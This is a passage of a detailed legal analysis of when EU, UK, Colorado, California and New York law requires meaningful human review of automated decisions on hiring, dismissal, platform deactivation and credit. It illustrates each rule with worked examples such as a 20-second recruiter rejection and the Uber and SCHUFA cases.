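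## Working out when the law requires a human reviewer

Before setting up a review, a deployer has to work out whether the law requires one. The laws differ a great deal, but four questions usually lead to the answer:

1. Is the decision significant enough for the law to cover it?
2. How much did the system contribute to it?
3. Does a person have to act before the decision, or only if somebody asks afterwards?
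4. What must that person be able to do?

The second question causes most of the trouble, because human review has two separate roles in these laws. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that the deployer may also have to provide it. An employer may therefore cite a recruiter's click as proof that it owes an applicant nothing, while a regulator sees the same click as a failure to give the applicant a proper review.

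Suppose the employer no longer lets its software send out rejections. A recruiter now opens the file of the man who applied to be a warehouse supervisor, sees his score of 41 out of 100 and rejects him within 20 seconds, without reading the cover letter that explains the gap in his work history. The recruiter formally made the decision, but whether it legally counts as a human decision depends on where the man applied.

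### Is the decision significant?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets an open-ended test. It covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending a welfare benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application usually doesn't change the applicant's legal rights, but it can still have a similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment as an example.

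The UK has kept this test, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads it broadly. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft guidance's examples include dynamic pricing and recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. The same decision can also affect some people much more than others. A frozen bank account, for example, is far more serious for someone whose rent is due than for someone with savings elsewhere. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO wants organisations to protect everyone in such cases, unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

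The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, instead lists the areas it covers: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It leaves out advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, so the ICO's example about teenagers would fall outside it. It also leaves out routine scheduling that doesn't materially affect things like access to work or pay. A program that moves a warehouse worker's shift from Tuesday to Wednesday is exempt, but one that halves her hours probably isn't.

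A list is easier for a deployer to apply, while an open test can cover harms that legislators did not foresee. Both kinds of law cover hiring, so the choice makes no difference to a job applicant.

### "Solely automated" under the GDPR

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the version the UK took over from the EU, which rules out such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or the person explicitly consents. Where a deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the outcome.

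Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an employer cannot escape the rule by having somebody press a button, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The EU's highest court went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

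If the recruiter's glance does not count, the employer needs one of the exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because someone who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. Necessity is more promising, because the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative to sifting them automatically. An employer with 1,000 applications would find this harder to argue, since staff could check all 900 rejections in 75 hours.

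The European Commission proposed loosening this exception in November 2025. Under its proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead, so the 75 hours would no longer count against the employer. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is easily confused with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect in July 2026. That regulation amends the EU AI Act, not Article 22. The change to Article 22 is in a separate bill, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

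### "No meaningful human involvement" in the UK

On February 5, 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European regulators had already interpreted "solely" in roughly this way. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work.

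The bigger change is in what a deployer may do once a decision counts as solely automated. Erskine-Fox describes it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now let software reject applicants with nobody involved, but the employer must tell them about the decision, let them give their side and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Much stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

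Neither the old law nor the new one defines meaningful involvement in detail. Inside Privacy says that the draft guidance reinforces the ICO's long-standing view, which the regulator set out in its earlier guidance on AI and data protection. To count as meaningfully involved, a reviewer has to:

- actively check the system's recommendation instead of applying it as a matter of routine
- have real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation
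- weigh up and interpret the recommendation in the light of all the available input data
- take other relevant factors into account as well

The draft also exempts systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as a payment terminal that declines certain types of card. An employer that automatically rejects everyone without a forklift licence could probably use this exemption. The warehouse employer could not, because although a person chose its cut-off of 60, the software produced the score of 41.

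Many employers seem not to realise that the rules apply to them. Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The sample is small, and the ICO's wording is cautious. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

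The ICO's criteria may still change. Its consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful, and could use them to approve or rule out 20-second reviews.

### "Materially influence" in Colorado

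Colorado's law may apply even when a person takes a full part in the decision, because it covers any system whose output "materially influences" a significant decision. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by limiting the options.

Influence is hard to prove because it happens in the recruiter's mind. The Act therefore allows the attorney general to set presumptions, and the rules he adopted on November 19, 2026, include one. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions.

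The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision-maker worked. By Staney's account, relevant evidence includes showing that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps.

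Under the rules, the presumption arises when a hiring manager looks at each candidate's score, even if the manager also reads work samples and holds interviews. That manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

The Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had a narrower presumption, which arose only if the output was also consistent with the outcome. An October draft kept this condition. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, that the condition confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate system would still trigger the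 presumption. The adopted rules seem to have moved consistency from the trigger to the rebuttal, which does little to meet the objection.

Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. If a careful recruiter reads all 900 files that the software would reject and puts 40 applicants back, the recruiter has agreed with the software 96% of the time without necessarily being influenced by it. But the employer can produce the recruiter's notes and working hours, whereas an applicant cannot find out how long anyone spent on his file, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer. The rule is harder on small employers that review applications properly but keep poor records.

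The presumption also creates a timing problem. A deployer must give notice before it uses a system that will materially influence a decision, but it can gather evidence against the presumption only after someone has made the decision. A cautious employer will therefore notify every applicant and try to rebut the presumption only in cases that end in a dispute.

### Before the decision or on request

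Article 22 of the GDPR encourages human review before a decision is made but does not always require it. Its ban on solely automated decisions does not apply to an employer that meaningfully involves a person before rejecting an applicant. An employer that relies on a contract or consent can let software decide and have a person review the decision afterwards if the applicant asks. In the UK, human review on request is normally enough. Some governments set the timing of review by how serious the decision is. A Canadian federal directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in the cases with the greatest impact.

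Colorado requires human review only when an applicant requests it after an adverse outcome. The employer has 30 days after a rejection to tell the applicant that the system played a part and what his rights are. Staney reports that if he asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The review could therefore end 75 days after the rejection, even if he requested it the day he received the notice.

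The employer also only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable". It would struggle to argue that eighteen short reviews are unreasonable, but it might try if several hundred rejected applicants asked for review at once.

### What the reviewer has to be able to do

Colorado's Act defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained in how to conduct the review and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for the applicant would include his cover letter, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

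Crenshaw's comments describe the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. They omit the requirements most likely to change the result, which concern the primary evidence, information about the system and the ban on defaulting to its output. A trained recruiter who could override the decision but saw only the number 41 would meet the requirements Crenshaw describes without satisfying the Act.

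Developers must give deployers instructions for human review where it applies, along with the system's known limitations, though they can withhold trade secrets. According to Staney, the adopted rules prohibit using AI to assist in the review. An employer therefore can't use a second AI system to check the first, and staff have to read long files without AI help.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

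The EU AI Act regulates the system itself. Its strictest duties apply to systems used for listed high-risk purposes, such as screening job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. The Act exempts some listed tools that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work, but none that profile people. The software that gave the applicant 41 points would therefore count as high-risk no matter how long the recruiter spent on his file.

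Article 14 is mainly about design. The developer has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

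Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could buy a system with an excellent override function and still break this rule by assigning oversight to a recruiter who doesn't know what the system's scores measure, or whose manager forbids overriding them.

Neither article requires a person to check every decision. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, how independently the system works and the setting, so an employer might comply by having trained staff monitor the results and examine a sample of the rejections. The articles also give the applicant no right to a fresh decision. Another part of the Act lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for an explanation of the system's role, and the GDPR still applies.

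These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them from August 2, 2026, through an amending regulation that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. Under the Act's grace period, systems already on the market generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that keeps using an old screening system unchanged could therefore avoid the oversight duties well beyond 2027.

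### The 20-second rejection under each law

| Law | What brings a decision under the rules | When a person has to act | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | It is significant and solely automated | Before the decision, or on request where an exception applies | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | It is significant and involved no meaningful human involvement | On request | In force since February 5, 2026 |
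| Colorado SB 26-189 | The system materially influenced it, which the state presumes if the deployer reviewed the score | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | Applies from January 1, 2027; enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system is on the high-risk list | While the system is in use | Applies from December 2, 2027 |

Under the GDPR, the rejection is probably solely automated, because the recruiter looked only at the score and had no other basis for the decision. The 20 seconds alone do not settle this, since a recruiter could notice in that time that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence. The rejection is unlawful unless the employer can rely on an exception.

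UK law would probably classify it the same way, especially as the recruiter relied entirely on profiling. The rejection would be lawful if the employer had told the applicant about the automated decision and offered him the safeguards. If the employer didn't do this, it was probably because it believed the recruiter's click made this a human decision.

In Colorado, the recruiter saw the score, so the presumption arises, and the employer has no evidence to rebut it. If the rejection came after January 1, 2027, the applicant could ask for a review by someone who would have to consider his cover letter. But if the employer refused, he could not sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The Act also gives employers 60 days to correct most violations before any action, a provision that expires in 2030. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in 2026–27 and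 assumed that it would take less than half of one full-time job. Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

The EU AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to the employer. Once they do, routine 20-second rejections would be strong evidence that the employer had not given its recruiters the training, authority or support they need. A regulator could act on that, but the applicant would still have to use the GDPR to get his own rejection reconsidered.

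Now suppose the recruiter spends five minutes on the file, reads the cover letter and still rejects him because he has never managed a team. The GDPR and UK rules on automated decisions would probably no longer apply. In Colorado the employer could probably rebut the presumption if the recruiter had kept notes. The AI Act's duties, once in force, would still apply because the employer is using the same system.

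### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

When human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, employers have a reason to provide the cheapest involvement that looks convincing. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each of 900 rejections finishes in five hours, while reading the files properly takes 75. If nobody checks, either review appears to take the employer outside Article 22, and the applicants get the same rejection email either way. The quick review saves the employer 70 hours, but the applicants may lose the right to human intervention they would have had if the employer had openly relied on software under one of the exceptions.

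The UK's looser rules weaken this incentive. An employer can openly leave all 900 rejections to software and review only the 18 that applicants challenge. This takes an hour and a half plus the time needed to send notices, which is less than pretending to review everyone would take. Some employers will still pretend, because they would rather not tell 900 people that software rejected them and that they can challenge the decision.

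Under California's privacy regulations, which take effect on January 1, 2027, a business can still avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who looks only at the 41 would not meet this test. But the test has no equivalent of Colorado's presumption, so it is still difficult to find out what the recruiter did.

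Colorado presumes that the score influenced the decision as soon as the recruiter sees it, so the five hours of clicking would gain the employer nothing. The employer can either spend 75 hours on real review and keep the evidence, or accept that the Act applies and handle the requests that come in. A properly documented review is the employer's main way to rebut the presumption, so Crenshaw goes too far in complaining that the October draft's presumption seemingly erased the incentive to conduct human review. But notices and 18 reviews will usually cost the employer less than 75 hours of reading, so Colorado may get rid of many sham reviews without getting many more real ones before the decision.

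The list of rebuttal evidence could also encourage employers to make a show of human review in another way. Decisions that go against the system help an employer's case, so the employer might tell recruiters to reinstate a few low-scoring applicants each month, whether or not they deserve it. Those reinstatements would not show how the recruiter handled the man with 41 points. The attorney general would do better to ask for evidence about the particular decision, such as which documents the recruiter opened and for how long. The Act requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, records reasonably necessary to show compliance, but it does not specifically require them to record either of these details.

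## Reviewing decisions on hiring, discipline and dismissal

An employer screening 1,000 applicants and an employer about to dismiss one worker may both need someone to check their software's recommendations, but they cannot do this in the same way. A reviewer can reasonably spend two hours on a dismissal, but spending two hours on each of 900 rejected applications would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

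A dismissed worker also has more at stake than a rejected applicant, because he loses an income and may have to explain the dismissal to his next employer. The applicant loses only a chance of a job, which is probably small when 1,000 people are competing for one post. Rejection does more harm if many employers use the same software, because a system that marks down career gaps can then reject the same person wherever he applies.

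### Screening thousands of applicants

Suppose the warehouse employer fills its supervisor job in three steps:

1. The software scores all 1,000 applications and rejects the 900 that score below 60.
2. A recruiter reads the other 100 and invites ten people to interview.
3. A manager interviews the ten and hires one.

People carry out the second and third steps, so the employer can truthfully tell a regulator that a person chooses everyone it hires. But nobody has looked at the 900 applicants rejected at the first step.

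Even a careful recruiter who reviews only the shortlist can remove applicants from it but cannot add any. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and the software shortlists 80 of them along with 20 applicants who could not. The recruiter will spot the 20 and remove them. She may also think well of the software, because it was right about 80 of the 100 people she saw. The other 70 suitable applicants are among the 900 the software rejected, and she never sees them.

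The employer also cannot tell from its records that an applicant was wrongly rejected, because it learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If the software company later uses those records to improve the system, the new version may repeat the error.

An employer that cannot spare the 75 hours needed to check all 900 applications could check 90 at random in seven and a half. It should find about seven suitable people, suggesting roughly 70 in total. If several of the seven have gaps in their work history, the employer can correct the scoring and run all 900 applications again, so that the check could help more than those seven people.

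The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), bill A9601, would ban employers from screening applicants with an automated system unless a person reviews its output before any final or adverse decision. Rejection is an adverse decision, so employers could not limit the review to shortlisted applicants. They would also have to tell applicants about the system, the type of data it analyses and the reviewer's role. Anyone turned down could ask for a further review by a person.

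The bill defines meaningful human review as a "deliberate evaluation" by somebody with authority to change the outcome. It omits the most important requirement, that the reviewer read the application. The reviewer has to evaluate the system's output, so an employer could argue that a recruiter who spends ten minutes studying the ranked list has deliberately evaluated the output for all 1,000 people. The bill also sets no deadline for reviews on request, so the employer could fill the post before the review takes place. Both problems would be easy to fix by requiring the reviewer to consider each application and by setting a time limit.

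The time that review takes is harder to deal with. For a small company, 75 hours per vacancy may be more than the software saves, and the company might go back to reading only the first 50 applications that arrive, which is no fairer to the other applicants. Assembly Member Hooks introduced A9601 in January 2026, and it went to the Labor Committee. If it does not pass before New York's two-year legislative session ends at the close of 2026, it will have to start again.

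### Disciplining or dismissing one worker

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) retells the episode because California law now requires something close to the human oversight Amazon said it had.

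Leaving decisions about workers entirely to AI may be fairly common. Supporters of the California law cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers (12% of all surveyed) let it make final decisions without human input. Companies like this often run surveys for publicity, so the figure is only a rough guide.

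The California Legislature's first attempt at a law, *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), failed. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. It would also have required employers to notify workers and job applicants about a wide range of systems, and banned them from using customer ratings as a system's main data for decisions about workers.

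Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the original bill in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the replacement bill, quotes his reasons. He agreed that employers could harm workers by misusing automated decision systems, but thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good workers, and that legislators should address unfair uses of the ratings instead of banning their use.

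The replacement bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notices, the notice to job applicants and eventually the ban on customer ratings. Newsom signed it as the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Act bans employers from relying solely on software to decide on discipline or dismissal, but it does not cover hiring. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

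The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets out what an employer has to do when a system recommends discipline or dismissal:

1. The employer may not rely solely on the system.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
3. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
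4. When the employer tells the worker about the decision, it must also give written notice that it relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.
5. If the worker asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the worker's own data that the system used.

The third step may not save the worker's job, because the employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence. The fifth step is weaker than in earlier versions, which entitled workers to a copy of twelve months of their data. A worker might spot somebody else's mistakes recorded under her name in a copy, but probably not in a description.

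The Act never requires the employer to hear the worker's side. It lists witness interviews among the things a reviewer may consider, but a company could complete all five steps without asking the worker what happened.

### Checking a score against its own data

The second step has a serious weakness because the reviewer may corroborate the decision using only "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). Other evidence, such as personnel files, a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's actual work, is optional.

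Suppose a warehouse system sets a target of 100 scans an hour and recommends dismissing an order picker who has averaged 78 for three weeks. She was slow because her supervisor had moved her to the garden furniture aisle, where every item is bulky, but the system still applied the target for small parcels. A manager opens the scan log and finds the same average. The manager has now corroborated the decision with data that the Act allows, even though the dismissal is unfair.

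The log might show that the picker scanned nothing for two hours because a fire alarm had emptied the building, or that somebody used her login while she was on holiday. The Act also seems to require more than a glance at the score, since the reviewer has to use the data behind it. But the log omits anything the scanner didn't record. The Act would stop the employer from using an output that the manager found misleading, but it doesn't require the manager to look beyond the log, which is necessary to find that out.

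*SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, describes the case of Ibrahim Diallo, who was eight months into a three-year contract at a company in Los Angeles when his entry pass stopped working. His former manager had been laid off and had not renewed his contract in a new computer system, which then sent orders to disable his accounts and escort him from the building. His new boss and a more senior director could not stop the system. They took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

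A reviewer who checked Diallo's dismissal only against the system's data would have seen that nobody had renewed his contract, and would have upheld the mistaken dismissal. The reviewer would have found the error at once by asking Diallo's boss whether he still worked there. SB 947 might not have covered him, because he was on a contract and the software seems to have followed fixed instructions.

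The Act explicitly permits use of the system's own data, so a court could require separate support only with difficulty, even though that is what "corroborating" ordinarily means. The employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), tells clients that a manager "will need to review" evaluations, personnel files, work product and interviews. This is good advice, but the Act does not require that much.

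SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947, required the reviewer to compile and review any other relevant information. As late as June 2026, SB 947 itself required an independent investigation. The legislature replaced this requirement with weaker wording before the final votes at the end of August, although Newsom had not objected to SB 7's duty to review in his veto message.

Employers had complained about the investigation. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association, quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, argued that investigating a single decision would be manageable in a small workforce but much harder at companies with thousands of workers and routine flags for attendance or productivity. It argued that staff would have to repeat work the system had already done.

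This objection seems overstated. Suppose a company has 2,000 workers, and its system produces 60 flags a month that could lead to discipline or dismissal. At two hours each, investigating them takes 120 hours a month, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. If staff time costs $40 an hour, each investigation costs $80, which is little compared with the cost of replacing a good worker. Minor warnings could get a shorter check. Legislators had also addressed part of the objection already. Their first version applied the duty whenever a system merely assisted with a decision, but they later limited it to employers that rely primarily on a system.

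An employer can solve the problem itself by requiring reviewers to consult at least one source that the system did not use. In the picker's case, a five-minute call to her supervisor would be enough.

### Enforcing the California law

The Act does not define "primarily", so employers may claim that a score was only one consideration among several. To address this, the Act shifts the burden of proof to the employer once somebody has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. This is broadly similar to Colorado's presumption.

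But the clause has a drafting mistake. It applies when an employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. Deactivation means blocking a worker's account on an app. The word appears to be left over from earlier versions that covered contractors. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses an employee. A court would probably reject that argument because the end of the same sentence mentions termination, but the legislature should correct the wording before July.

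Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act directly. An earlier version would have let workers sue. A dismissed picker might still be able to seek the penalty under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many breaches of the Labor Code.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs $80 and skipping it counts as one violation, an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews whenever the chance of being caught was below 16%. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer that ignores the Act altogether risks more than the penalty alone. The Commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, which may matter more to the picker than any fine.

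Unions can agree to waive the Act if their collective agreement says so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management. This could be a good trade for workers whose union has won a proper investigation and a hearing.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

SB 947 covers only employees. The June 2026 version also covered independent contractors, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. Much of the best evidence about automated dismissal comes from independent contractors, because ride-hailing companies manage drivers largely through software.

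A group of drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. They wanted to know how it had reached those decisions, and the GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Uber replied that the decisions were not solely automated, because its staff had investigated each case. The district court accepted this in 2021.

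The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. A companion judgment on how Uber's systems allocated rides and set pay also gave drivers rights to information.

The first judgment is useful beyond Uber because it identifies evidence that an employer can produce. A company that claims a person reviewed a dismissal should be able to name someone who understood the system and show that this person asked the worker for an explanation. The manager who opened the picker's scan log could not show that they had asked the picker for one. That review might satisfy SB 947, but it would be weak evidence of human involvement in an Amsterdam court.

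A separate case led to a much bigger penalty in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

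The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while deactivated, and if their ratings stayed low, the systems deactivated them permanently. The authority concluded that these decisions were fully automated, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The Board says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has stopped the violations.

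The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Such a suspicion needs a conversation with the driver, because location records can show that the driver took a longer route, but the driver may have been avoiding a closed road, or the passenger may have asked for a stop. A low rating is also ambiguous, since passengers may be punishing the driver for traffic or a high price.

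Uber has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate and told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. It also said that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. These changes may help Uber argue for a smaller fine, but they do not rebut the finding about its earlier conduct.

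Uber's last assurance concerns permanent deactivation, but temporary deactivation can also be costly. A driver who normally earns €800 a week loses €1,600 if the review takes two weeks. But a platform sometimes has good reason to act immediately, for example when somebody seems to be driving on another person's account. A reasonable compromise would be to let software block the account for a few hours while a reviewer contacts the driver, and to pay the driver for lost work if the suspicion proves wrong.

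The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, behind the €1.2 billion that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. If it survives the appeal, it should lead large platforms to take human review seriously. But it came at least four years after the events and does not compensate the drivers.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 also sets rules specifically for people who work through apps, such as those for ride-hailing and food delivery. Its rules on human review protect self-employed people as well as employees.

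Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This appears to rule out even the short automatic block suggested above, so a platform that wants to act at night will need reviewers on duty then. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and access to a contact person who can discuss it. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

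The directive also requires oversight of the system as a whole. Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, and involve workers' representatives. The staff responsible need the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority, but SB 947 does not. This protection could matter to a reviewer whose manager complains that she reinstates too many drivers.

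The main weakness of requiring a decision to be "taken by a human being" is that a person could still meet the requirement by quickly approving a software recommendation. The duty to give reasons makes this harder, but software can also write the reasons. National courts may need to ask the same questions as the Amsterdam court, including whether the reviewer spoke to the worker.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a worker normally cannot sue a private company under the directive. A suspended driver's rights therefore depend on what the driver's country has enacted, and a driver in a country that missed the deadline has to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law. The European Commission can sue late governments, but the process can take years.

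### Enforcement in recruitment

The Uber cases began with drivers who knew they had lost their accounts, but a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether anyone read his application, so he has little reason to complain to a regulator. Regulators that wait for complaints will therefore see far fewer about hiring than about dismissal, even if the problem is just as common in hiring.

In the UK, the ICO looked for problems itself by talking to 30 employers about their recruitment tools. It found that employers had misunderstood the law, but this method would not reliably expose an employer that only pretends to review applications, because the ICO relies largely on what employers tell it.

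The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Participating national regulators will examine it through questionnaires or formal investigations, and the Board will combine their findings. This should give a much broader picture of hiring than one regulator could get alone, but an employer may be able to answer a questionnaire by describing how carefully it interviews shortlisted candidates. Regulators would learn more by picking 20 rejected applicants at random and asking the employer to show who opened each application, what they read and when.

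## Reviewing decisions on credit

A mistaken loan refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken job rejection, because the lender can usually still make the loan weeks later.

Suppose the claims clerk has finished her course and found work as a bookkeeper. She applies online for an $8,000 loan to buy a car, and the lender refuses her within seconds.

### From application to refusal

The refusal comes at the end of a short sequence:

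1. The clerk enters her income, her expenses and how long she has been in her job. The lender also buys a report from a credit agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments.
2. Software applies fixed rules, such as refusing anyone who is bankrupt.
3. A statistical model turns the remaining data into a score, which estimates how likely she is to repay.
4. The software compares the score with a cut-off and sends an offer or a refusal.

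The cut-off depends on how much the lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If it earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,400 on each default, it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default, because 90 repaid loans earn $54,000 and ten defaults lose the same amount. If people who score 620 have a 10% risk of default, the lender sets the cut-off at 620.

The clerk scores 570. The agency's report includes a credit card payment missed by another woman with the same name, which lowers the clerk's score by 45 points. She loses another 30 points because she has been in her job for only three months. The model does not count her eleven years at the insurer.

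A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid without making a mistake. If 20% of applicants who score 570 would default, a lender that refuses them all also turns away the 80% who would repay, because it cannot tell the two groups apart. A reviewer can improve on this only by finding something that distinguishes an applicant from others with the same score.

A person can become involved in a credit decision at three points. Before the decision, many lenders send borderline applications to an underwriter, an employee who reads documents such as payslips and bank statements. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the lender to reconsider. She can also ask the credit agency or the lender to correct her data, after which the software can calculate a new score without anyone exercising judgement.

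The clerk may need both a correction and a human review. Suppose her lender sends scores from 600 to 619 to an underwriter. The wrongly recorded missed payment has pushed her below that range, so nobody reads her file. Correcting the error would raise her score to 615, which is still below the cut-off but high enough for an underwriter to look at her work history.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Many lenders buy a ready-made score, which can leave an applicant with nobody to explain a refusal. This happened to a woman known as OQ, whom a lender turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

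The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, treats producing a score as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender draws strongly on it. The court reasoned as follows:

- The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
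- SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
- The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

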